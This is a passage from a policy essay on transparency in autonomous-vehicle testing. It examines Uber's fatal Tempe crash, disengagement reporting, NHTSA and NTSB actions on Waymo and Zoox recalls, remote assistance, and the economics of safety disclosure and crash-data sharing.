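A year later, an Uber executive told Ducey's deputy chief of staff by email that Uber would start testing "some self-driving functionality" that weekend, with safety drivers at the wheel. The executive also asked for the name of "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police whom Uber could tell. The Guardian published a story about these emails ten days after one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The emails showed Ducey's staff working closely with Uber as it began testing without informing the public, according to CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship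 with Arizona governor*.

Ducey's office called the story "completely false" in a statement printed in ABC15's *Emails detail close relationship between Governor Ducey and Uber*. It pointed out that the executive order was already a year old when Uber sent the email, and quoted a local article from four days before the email which said that companies were already testing self-driving cars in the state. 12 News, a Phoenix television station that obtained the emails itself, agreed that the cars were no secret. Waymo's cars had been in the state since April 2016. But the station added that all the companies "operate in secrecy", because Arizona did not ask how safely their cars drove.

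The governor's evidence shows that Arizonans could have known about self-driving cars in general, but not that anyone had told them about Uber's, which the quoted passage doesn't mention. The Guardian seems to have been right that Uber started testing without telling the public, though "secret" is a strong word for a test that Uber had described to the governor's staff and planned to mention to the police. Ducey's office also said it had given the newspaper the emails the previous September, six months before the fatal crash. So a persistent outsider could find out when the tests began, but the state had no performance records to release.

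Uber publicized its second arrival in Arizona, but none of the publicity included a safety figure. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco, then abandoned the pilot rather than apply for a California testing permit, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. The next day it announced that the cars were on a truck to Arizona, in a statement quoted in Kokalitcheva's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (2016). Governor Ducey met the cars at the state Capitol and said, "California may not want you," according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Did Governor allow Uber to test self-driving cars in secret?* Arizona's transportation department presented the absence of "special permits or licensing" as an attraction in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016).

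### What the software did in Tempe

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

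The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two predictions above |
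| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Two design choices explain most of the table. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also predicted movement partly from the type of object. By default, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and an unknown object would stay still, but not that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only while it consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

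At 1.2 seconds, the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation requiring either braking harder than about 70% of the force of gravity or a very sudden change in braking. Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in an emergency because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when that second began.

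After the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limit allowed only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber set both to switch off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that Volvo had not designed the brakes to select between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in closed-course tests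 by Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, the standard car either stopped in time for a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

The conflict between Uber's and Volvo's systems was real but fixable. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

### The person in the driver's seat

With the factory braking off and the software's own braking limited, Uber relied heavily on its safety driver. The driver in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

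The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture. People are bad at supervising automation, and they get worse at it as the automation gets more reliable. Uber nonetheless cut the crew in each car from two people to one in the fall of 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to log events. Uber said the smaller crews let it run more test cars. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine, but it probably missed other violations.

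Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations did that job as well, without experience in safety management. Uber's policy called for drug tests before hiring, at random and after crashes, but the company never tested this driver, even after Herzberg's death. (The NTSB found no sign that the driver was impaired.)

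Arizona's weak oversight also contributed to the crash, according to the NTSB. On March 1, 2018, seventeen days before the crash, Ducey had signed a new order requiring companies that tested empty cars to file a statement that they met some basic conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements, and Uber did not have to file one because its cars had a driver aboard. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, when Uber had already stopped. As of November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

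### What outsiders could have known

Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents before Herzberg's death in which the automated system was driving, dating from September 2016 to March 2018. The table compares what people outside Uber could have known before her death with what California's crash and disengagement reports would have added.

| Fact | Who could have known | In California-style reports? |
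|---|---|---|
| Uber was testing in Arizona | Anyone, at least from December 2016 | Yes |
| One person per car | Uber, and anyone who looked inside | Not necessarily |
| 37 crashes and incidents | Uber; other people involved knew of their own | Mostly |
| How often drivers took over | Uber | Yes, after a delay |
| Volvo's braking switched off | Uber and Volvo | No |
| No expectation of jaywalking, and the one-second delay | Uber | No |
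| 18 drivers caught using phones | Uber | No |

Someone reading the crash list would not have foreseen the Tempe crash and might well have felt reassured. In 33 of the 37 cases, another vehicle hit Uber's car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped car. Uber's cars hit something in only two cases. One hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and the other hit a parked car after the driver swerved away from oncoming traffic.

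Data on the takeovers would have been more useful. According to 12 News, the New York Times reported shortly after Herzberg's death that Uber was failing to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo's cars averaged 5,600 miles. Comparisons between companies' disengagement counts are unreliable, including this one, but Uber's failure to meet its own target is harder to dismiss. Still, no one could have learned from that number that the software did not expect people to cross in the middle of a block.

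Uber could have worked out that danger for itself. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber used motorized dummies to train its drivers for this. The problem was that Uber knew about a common hazard and relied on a single, poorly supervised person to deal with it. More public disclosure would have helped only if someone outside the company had understood the danger and had the power to act on it.

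There is some evidence that a regulator would have acted. Pennsylvania had no guidance for self-driving tests when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. The state published guidance four months after the crash, and officials told the NTSB that Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced it. Under the guidance, companies testing above 25 mph must put a second person in the front or give a lone driver enhanced training. Officials could have written that rule earlier if they had known how Uber supervised its drivers, although they might not have acted without a death.

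### What California made Apple reveal

The table shows what Apple reported to California. The figures come from Fortune (2021) and a ranking by Steve Crowe, an editor at the trade publication The Robot Report. The 2018 count of disengagements is calculated from the published rate.

| Year | Apple's test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 79,745 | About 69,500 | 1.1 |
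| 2019 | 7,544 | 64 | 118 |
| 2020 | 18,805 | 130 | 145 |

The most informative column is the mileage, which shows that Apple cut its public-road testing in California by more than 90% in 2019, then partly restored it. Such a secretive company would have been unlikely to announce this voluntarily. But the filings cover only California's public roads, and an outsider could not tell whether Apple had given up on a design, moved its testing elsewhere or decided to rely more on simulation.

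The disengagements are much harder to interpret. When the 2018 figures came out, The Robot Report called Apple's performance "amateurish" and suggested it might explain why the company had reportedly laid off more than 200 people from the project. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement every 11,017 miles, so at face value its cars were 10,000 times better.

The state then published Apple's full filing. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) reports that in the filing, Apple explained how it counted disengagements and said it had changed its procedures partway through the year. From April 2017 to June 2018, Apple's cars covered 24,604 miles and drivers took control 40,198 times, or about 1.6 times per mile. Apple's software can hardly have become a hundred times better between 2018 and 2019, so the change in counting probably explains most of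 the jump.

Fortune took the smaller change, from 118 to 145 miles per disengagement, as a sign that the technology had improved. At the 2019 rate, Apple would have had about 159 disengagements in 2020 instead of 130. Apple had only 64 disengagements in 2019, so a difference of that size could easily be chance, even if Apple counted in the same way and drove on similar roads both years.

Apple's yearly counts of miles and disengagements also could not show what it meant to build, or whether it had switched off any of its test cars' factory safety systems. If Apple had made the same braking decisions as Uber, the public could not have learned of them from these counts.

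Uber's case shows how much the reporting duty mattered. It had published no mileage or disengagement figures for Arizona, but it had to file them in California once it eventually got a permit there. In February 2019, eleven months after Herzberg's death, Crowe listed Uber at 26,899 miles in California for 2018, with a disengagement every 0.4 miles, the worst rate in the ranking. Applying for the permit in December 2016 would not have helped much, since companies that began testing in California that year did not have to report disengagements until early 2018. Uber's first figures would have appeared only weeks before the crash and would have left out Arizona.

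### Voluntary safety self-assessments

The federal government responded to this gap mainly with voluntary reporting. In September 2017, NHTSA published guidance listing 12 safety topics, including how a car detects objects, what it does when something fails and how it interacts with people. It encouraged developers to publish a *safety self-assessment* explaining their approach to each. NHTSA did not approve or evaluate the reports it received.

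Few companies took part. By November 2019, NHTSA had 16 reports, while California had issued permits to more than 60 developers. By 2020, 23 of the 66 companies with California permits had submitted a report, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. Ensar Becic, an NTSB project manager, told an industry conference that some reports were detailed and technical "while some are marketing brochures". Uber published its first in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash.

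The brochures are not surprising, given what NHTSA asked for. NHTSA described the self-assessments partly as a way to build public trust, and a company can build trust with a reassuring description and no test results. Even a conscientious report might have left out the facts that mattered in Tempe. For example, the guidance only encouraged companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor drivers' attention.

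The NTSB therefore recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety.

NHTSA had a point about measurement, because there was no accepted test for whether a car's software recognized pedestrians well enough. Just making the reports mandatory might have produced another 40 that read like brochures. But even without such a test, a reviewer can ask how many people are in the car, whether anyone checks that they are watching the road, and which factory safety systems are off. Pennsylvania's officials were already reviewing plans of this kind. Six companies applied, and the officials asked each of them for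 more information or clarification before granting a permit.

NHTSA asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable, but by February 2021 the NTSB had marked both recommendations "Open—Unacceptable Response". NTSB (2021) also criticized a newer program in which companies voluntarily gave NHTSA information about their testing, because their reports generally contained little of technical or safety value. In December 2020, NHTSA had listed mandatory disclosure as an option in a notice about future safety rules, but its 2021 Standing General Order did not require companies to explain their safeguards before testing.

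The latest dated ruling on the two recommendations is from March 2023, when they had the same "unacceptable" status and NTSB (2023) wrote that NHTSA was failing to provide the safeguards needed for testing on public roads. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an undated NTSB page, mentions events as late as September 2024. It marks several other recommendations as closed, including the one to Uber, but not these two.

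## What regulators learned from the reports

Regulators seldom explain what they learned from a particular report, but they leave dated records when they open an investigation, find a defect, obtain a recall or change a rule. NHTSA's files on Waymo and Zoox show where the agency got the information behind several of these actions. In the longest-running case, much of it came from a television station and a school district.

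### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while children were getting off. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video that month of a Waymo driving around a school bus.

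NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The Standing General Order did not require a report because there had been no crash. NHTSA had only one incident on file, but it thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release that reached most of the company's cars in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on.

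In the recall report, Waymo says it identified the first known case through its own monitoring. That case also occurred on September 22 and may be the Atlanta incident, although Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA describes one that stopped. Waymo doesn't say when it spotted the event, so either the company or the television station could have noticed first. Waymo mentions neither the broadcast nor NHTSA's investigation in its chronology.

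The Atlanta incident prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*. In a letter to Waymo, the district listed 19 illegal passes since the school year began. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

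Five of the 19 incidents happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. According to Waymo's recall report, the company only began installing the fix that day and finished on November 17. Some of the five cars may not have had the fix yet, in which case the assurance was premature.

In late November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district wanted, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on December 2 to recall the software and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. It refused to suspend service, saying its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

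### The fix and the remote assistant

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the agency's own investigation.

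The fault described in Waymo's recall report was that the software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus. Correcting that error could not prevent a remote assistant from giving the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, which partly supports Waymo's point about human drivers. But a human driver who passes a bus in Austin makes one mistake, while a bad instruction to remote assistants or a bad software release can affect the whole fleet.

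Another Waymo illegally passed an Austin school bus on March 25, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On November 6, nearly a year after Waymo's recall fix, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

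### The child in Santa Monica

A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. Waymo told NHTSA that day, five days before its written report was due. It filed the report on January 28, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). NHTSA had counted on this kind of voluntary contact when it dropped the one-day reporting deadline.

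The child had got out of a car in a line of traffic and hurried across the street in front of the Waymo car, and suffered minor injuries. According to CBT News' *NHTSA opens probe after Waymo strikes child*, Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and that in a simulation a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

Waymo's comparison covers only how quickly a human driver in the same situation would brake. NHTSA wants to know, more broadly, whether the car should have been more cautious before the child appeared, given the school, the crossing guard and the other children. A careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph.

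A 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, where the speed limit was 25 mph, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A car traveling at 17 mph covers that distance in under two seconds. The preliminary report does not give the car's speed inside the slower zone or a probable cause.

The NTSB had video from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car. In its opening document, NHTSA said the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB said the child crossed between two vehicles in a line waiting at a stop sign. The difference could matter because a driver might expect people to get out of cars in a school drop-off line. A second agency with a second source of video is therefore useful even when the company reports promptly.

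### Zoox's ten months of private meetings

Zoox's 2025 recall for unnecessary braking began with ordinary crash reports. On April 24, 2024, one of its test cars in Las Vegas braked too hard for a nearby cyclist, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, another test car wrongly anticipated a collision and braked, and it was also hit from behind by a motorcycle. Zoox reported each crash to NHTSA the next day and offered to discuss it. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 10.

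NHTSA then asked for data on hard braking across the fleet. It concluded that Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions, three of which involved injuries, according to its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). One of the four had not met the threshold for a crash report, so NHTSA learned more by investigating than it could have from crash reports alone. But it had used those reports to decide what to investigate.

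Zoox did not agree that there was a defect. The company met NHTSA at least seven times during the investigation and argued that both problems were unlikely to recur and not very severe. By November 7, 2024, it had updated all its cars. It decided on a recall in March 2025, which its chronology says was "in light of NHTSA's position and in the interest of promoting transparency". The agency seems to have won the argument, but no outsider could follow it at the time.

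Zoox moved much faster after a crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. When a Zoox car was traveling above 40 mph, its software could overestimate the chance that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep moving forward. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the company paused all driverless driving, resumed it two days later only on slower routes, and had new software in every car by April 17. It told NHTSA about the crash on April 13 and filed the recall on May 1.

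### Recalls that follow the repair

In July 2026, Waymo recalled software that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a company committee had started reviewing incidents in Phoenix on April 20. Waymo restricted freeway driving, introduced new precautions and lifted the restrictions. Then on May 18, seven cars drove into active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Although Waymo had been unwilling to limit its service around Austin's schools, it restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes.

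The table counts days from the first event in each company's or agency's record. "None listed" means the recall report mentions no NHTSA investigation.

| Case | Who noticed first | Investigation opened | Fix installed in all affected cars | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox: unnecessary braking | Zoox | 16 days | 197 days | 323 days |
| Zoox: car leaving a driveway | Zoox | None listed | 9 days | 23 days |
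| Waymo: school buses | Waymo or a television station | 25 days | 56 days, though incidents continued | 79 days |
| Waymo: child in Santa Monica | Waymo | 5 days | No fix announced | No recall announced |
| Waymo: freeway construction | Waymo | None listed | 79 days | 82 days |

In all four recalls, the company had updated every affected car before it filed. Robotaxi companies own their cars and can change the software remotely, so a recall requires no garage visits. It still puts a description of the fault, the repair and the dates on the public record, and lets NHTSA reopen the matter if the repair fails.

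A recall is therefore a poor measure of what a regulator discovered. In the driveway and freeway cases, the companies appear to have found and fixed the faults themselves. NHTSA's influence is clearest in the braking case, where the company had already fixed the problem but still denied that it was a defect.

None of these recall reports describes a change to a federal rule. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations from both Waymo investigations, but NHTSA can decline them, as it did after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

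### Facts that stay with the regulator

NHTSA can demand far more than a crash report contains. On December 3, 2025, it sent Waymo twelve requests about school buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency asked for video of each incident, any recording of remote assistance, images of the path the software had planned, and an explanation of the car's decision. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would supply the exposure figure that the crash file lacks.

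Very little of this reaches the public. NHTSA sent similar questions after the Santa Monica crash, including how often each car had driven through a school zone. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers appear to be redacted. In the November filing on school buses, the number of incidents from Waymo and the overall total are marked confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

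Without those totals, outsiders cannot tell whether the fix helped, even if they know that "most" incidents came after it. Suppose NHTSA had counted 50 incidents, 20 before the fix and 30 after it. The 20 would have happened over roughly 12 weeks of school, or 1.7 a week. If the 30 were spread over the next 35 or so school weeks, the rate would have fallen by about half, to 0.9 a week, which would mean the fix had helped, though not enough.

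But Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If all 30 happened before April, they would fall within about 15 school weeks, and the rate would have risen to two a week before the incidents stopped. These figures are hypothetical, and citations are not a complete count of incidents. NHTSA may well know which account is closer to the truth, but the public has to trust its interpretation, as does a school district deciding whether to ask for another suspension.

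The causes of the incidents are also hard to check. FOX 7 Austin reported that the district's videos went back to the first week of classes in August, weeks before the first event in Waymo's recall report. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it recalled. Either some of the earlier passes had a different cause or Waymo's account of when the problem began was incomplete. Knowing which is true would help explain why the incidents continued.

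### The case for reporting in confidence

Confidentiality probably helps regulators most with information they don't yet know to ask for. Zoox offered to discuss its crashes within a day and later talked NHTSA through lane crossings that had hurt nobody. A company might be slower to do this if every tentative explanation went straight to competitors, reporters and lawyers. Early explanations are often wrong, and engineers need to be able to correct them without appearing to have misled anyone.

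The argument is weaker for answers to a formal request, because the company must give them or face penalties. NHTSA still has good reason to protect images of how the software interprets a scene, and privacy could justify blurring a video of schoolchildren. But publishing the number of times a car passed a stopped school bus would reveal little about how the software works, and the children's parents have an obvious interest in knowing it.

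Confidentiality also does not guarantee candor. Cruise's staff met with regulators privately and still failed to mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. In the school bus case, the best protection against an incomplete account was footage from the school district's own cameras, which NHTSA could compare with Waymo's assurance.

### How often people help the cars

The January 12 incident raised the question of how often people assist robotaxis remotely, which the companies have refused to answer in public. In 2026, robotaxi companies told US senators that people do assist their vehicles remotely but would not say how often.

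How often cars ask for help matters because rare human errors add up. If assistants gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, a fleet that made 10,000 requests a day would get about one such answer a day, while a fleet that made 100 would get one about every three months. An outsider who knows about one wrong answer in Austin can't tell which of these fleets Waymo's is closer to.

The companies could reasonably object that a raw count of requests, like a count of disengagements, would make a cautious company look worse. But they could address this by also publishing how many requests involved a safety decision and how often the assistant was wrong, so the objection isn't much of a reason to withhold the count.

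NHTSA may not know how often cars request remote assistance in ordinary driving either. In its school bus letter, the agency asked about its role, both generally and in each incident, but did not ask for this figure.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with two of these problems. It provides for independent inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to find out what went wrong, not to assign blame. It also makes it a crime for a company regulated under the act to withhold or falsify certain safety information, with heavier penalties when the offence is connected to a death or serious injury.

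The US already has something like each of these. The NTSB investigates independently, and prosecutors charged Cruise over a false record. But the NTSB chooses to investigate only a small number of road crashes, and the Cruise charge depended on intent to influence a federal investigation. A specific offense of withholding safety information would suit a case in which staff left out an important fact without planning to deceive. How much the offense covers in practice will depend on what British regulations require companies to provide.

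Most of the act applies only once ministers bring it into force and write those regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger pilots from spring 2026. On that timetable, the inspectors and the new offenses are not yet operating, so there is no evidence yet on whether they make companies more candid.

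### Proposals for a national repository

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, has recommended a national data repository as part of a wider federal framework for self-driving vehicles. Legislation in Congress had stalled when Axios reported on the idea in 2026.

A repository that only copied NHTSA's existing crash file would add little. Even with mileage added, that file would not have revealed the problem in Atlanta or Austin, because none of those cars hit anything. To be useful, a repository would also have to include traffic violations, and accept reports of them from police and school districts as well as from the companies.

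It could also have two levels of access. Regulators and approved researchers might see video and software details, while everyone else saw counts, mileage, locations and the status of each repair. NHTSA could then still protect Waymo's software, and parents in Austin could find out how many times Waymo's cars had passed a stopped school bus since the fix.

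## Whether disclosure makes operations safer

Of the six self-driving programmes, Waymo's discloses the most and has the best-documented low crash rate. This pattern could have arisen even if openness did not make its cars safer.

### Pressure, learning and selection

One way disclosure could make operations safer is through *outside pressure*. If riders, reporters and city officials can read about every crash, each crash would harm the company more, so the company would work harder to prevent the next one.

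Companies might also learn from each other's failures. If Zoox publishes a fault, Waymo can test its own cars for it. But a company that publishes nothing can use the report too, so learning could make the whole industry safer without making open companies safer than secretive ones. Learning alone therefore can't explain a difference in safety between them.

Or safe companies may choose to be open because their record makes them look good, which is a *selection* effect. In that case, forcing a dangerous company to publish would not prevent any crashes.

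The clearest test would be to make a secretive company publish its record, then see whose crashes fall.

| Explanation | Effect on the company that has to publish | Effect on its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure | Fewer crashes | None |
| Learning | None | Fewer crashes of the published kind |
| Selection | None | None |

All three could be true at once, so a researcher would need several companies that had to start publishing at different times, and mileage and crash counts from before each start date, preferably from someone other than the company.

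The self-driving car programmes provide almost no evidence on whether disclosure makes operations safer. Comparing California, which had reporting rules, with Arizona, which had none, would require crash counts that Arizona did not make companies report. The federal order then covered every company at once, which left no companies outside it to compare.

Tesla's release of its robotaxi narratives in May 2026 is the closest thing to a test of how disclosure affects safety at a single company. But Tesla's fleet was changing at the same time, and it had reported only 17 crashes. Reliably detecting a 20% fall in a crash rate takes about 350 crashes before the release, assuming equal mileage before and after.

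Learning is even harder to detect. One test would be whether Tesla's and Zoox's cars passed fewer stopped school buses after Waymo published its school bus fault, but the federal file lists only crashes, so there is no count of those passes.

### Why silence looks like bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that companies can be expected to disclose voluntarily. Suppose every company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, and customers pay according to the safety they expect.

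If nobody publishes, customers assume that each company scores 50, the average. Companies above 50 then gain by publishing. Only companies below 50 stay silent, so customers lower their guess for them to 25, and those above 25 publish too. The guess keeps halving until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. This process, called *unraveling*, requires no regulator.

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. A company with score *q* now gets *q − c* if it publishes, where *c* is the cost. If all companies below some threshold *t* stay silent, customers assume that a silent company scores *t ÷ 2*. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

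*t − c = t ÷ 2, so t = 2c*

| Cost of publishing | Companies that stay silent | Average score of silent companies | Average score of companies that publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a company scoring 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | Below 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 30 | Below 60 | 30 | 80 |
| 50 | All | 50 | None publish |

In the model, whenever some companies publish and others don't, those that publish score 50 points higher on average. Publishing doesn't make any company safer, because every score is fixed in advance. Selection alone would therefore produce a large safety gap between open and secretive companies.

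In the model, a company might also hide a fairly good record. If a company scores 55 and publishing costs 30, it nets 25 by publishing. Customers assume a silent company scores 30, so it does better by staying silent even though they badly underestimate it.

Tesla's robotaxis may have been in a similar position, since the narratives Tesla withheld turned out to be less damning than the coded fields had suggested. The blank narratives were not proof of a terrible record, because Tesla may have withheld them for competitive reasons. It had argued that releasing crash data would help its rivals.

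In the model, a silent company starts to publish when disclosure becomes less burdensome or when people's guesses about the company get bad enough. Bad guesses could explain Tesla's decision, given the alarming press estimates of its crash rate, but this is a guess about its motives. The model's single score is also too simple for Tesla's record, because the narratives made the software look better but the remote operators look worse.

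Unraveling also depends on customers noticing that a company has withheld information and inferring that the information is probably unfavorable. Most robotaxi riders have probably never heard of a crash narrative. Businesses may not disclose information even when doing so is easy. Restaurants in Los Angeles had official hygiene scores for years before 1998, but economists who studied them describe the result as "zero disclosure". That changed only with the introduction of a standard card for restaurant windows.

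Regulators can make disclosure less burdensome as well as require it. A standard form helps. So does a rule that covers every competitor, because a company that has to reveal its failures loses less if it can also read about everyone else's.

### What industry insiders think of sharing

How much companies could learn from each other depends partly on what they are willing to share. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations in 2023 for *My Precious Crash Data*, speaking with each for 50 to 90 minutes. One was a professor, and the others worked for carmakers, suppliers and self-driving technology companies. All twelve worked with data on crashes, near-crashes and other dangerous situations.

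None reported using such data from outside sources to design vehicles, though they saw the benefits of sharing. One complained that a huge number of cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. Most of the companies already blurred faces, so privacy was not a serious obstacle to sharing, and Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that it may be more of an excuse.

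The main obstacle was that crash data can reveal how a company works. The interviewees described four kinds of information that a rival could extract:

- how the company defines a dangerous event;
- how it has built its machine learning system, including sensors and features it hasn't released;
- where its cars fail;
- who might be legally liable.

For example, a cyclist or motorcyclist hit in a serious collision will probably end up on the ground, so one interviewee's team searched its data for people lying on the ground to find such crashes. This idea is obvious in hindsight, but the interviewee's competitors may not have thought of it.

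Finding and labeling these events is expensive. One company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label data. Several interviewees said that identifying a safety problem could take more time and money than solving it. Sharing was politically difficult even between teams in the same company.

### The case for keeping crash data private

The companies reasonably argue that if one of them pays to discover a hazard and its rivals get the discovery for free, it has less reason to look for the next one. Zoox found 62 unnecessary lane crossings because it searched its driving data. A rule that made it hand over the labeled data and the search method might lead every company to search less. Patents solve a similar problem for inventions by giving inventors temporary exclusive rights in return for publication, but facts about hazards, such as that cyclists sometimes fall over, cannot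 be patented.

This argument is strong for labeled sensor data but much weaker for crash narratives like Tesla's, which take little work to write and reveal nothing about the company's machine learning system.

The interviewees may also have overestimated what their companies stood to lose. Many thought their own company was ahead in some area, such as labeling, simulation or choosing what data to collect. "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," one said. If they were right, each company was also behind in the areas where others led, so it could gain from a trade.

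Some people argue that companies owe the public this information even if disclosure harms them. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, compare road tests to medical experiments on people who never agreed to take part. US rules sometimes allow research on emergency patients who cannot consent, but researchers must consult the community and publish the results. Goedicke and colleagues want similar conditions for self-driving companies that test on public roads. They add that a dangerous road situation threatens every company's cars, so a company that doesn't disclose one makes its rivals' tests riskier than necessary.

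That is a good moral argument for sharing, but rivals still have to use what they read. In October 2023 the public learned that a Cruise car had driven on with an injured woman underneath it. Nineteen months later, a Zoox car started moving with a scooter rider on the ground beside it. Cruise's well-known failure did not prevent a fairly similar one at Zoox, although the software faults were different and Zoox may well have studied Cruise's crash.

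### Ways to share less than everything

Sandhaus and colleagues propose several compromises. Companies could contribute dangerous situations to a shared simulator without handing over their recordings or software. If one company had trouble with a cyclist emerging from behind a bus at dusk, every company could test its software on that scene. Universities could hold limited sets of data and publish research on them. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics than with competitors. Governments could define which safety knowledge companies must share and which they may keep private, and help pay for preparing the data.

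One interviewee's company was working on *federated learning*, which trains a shared model on each company's data in turn without the data leaving that company.

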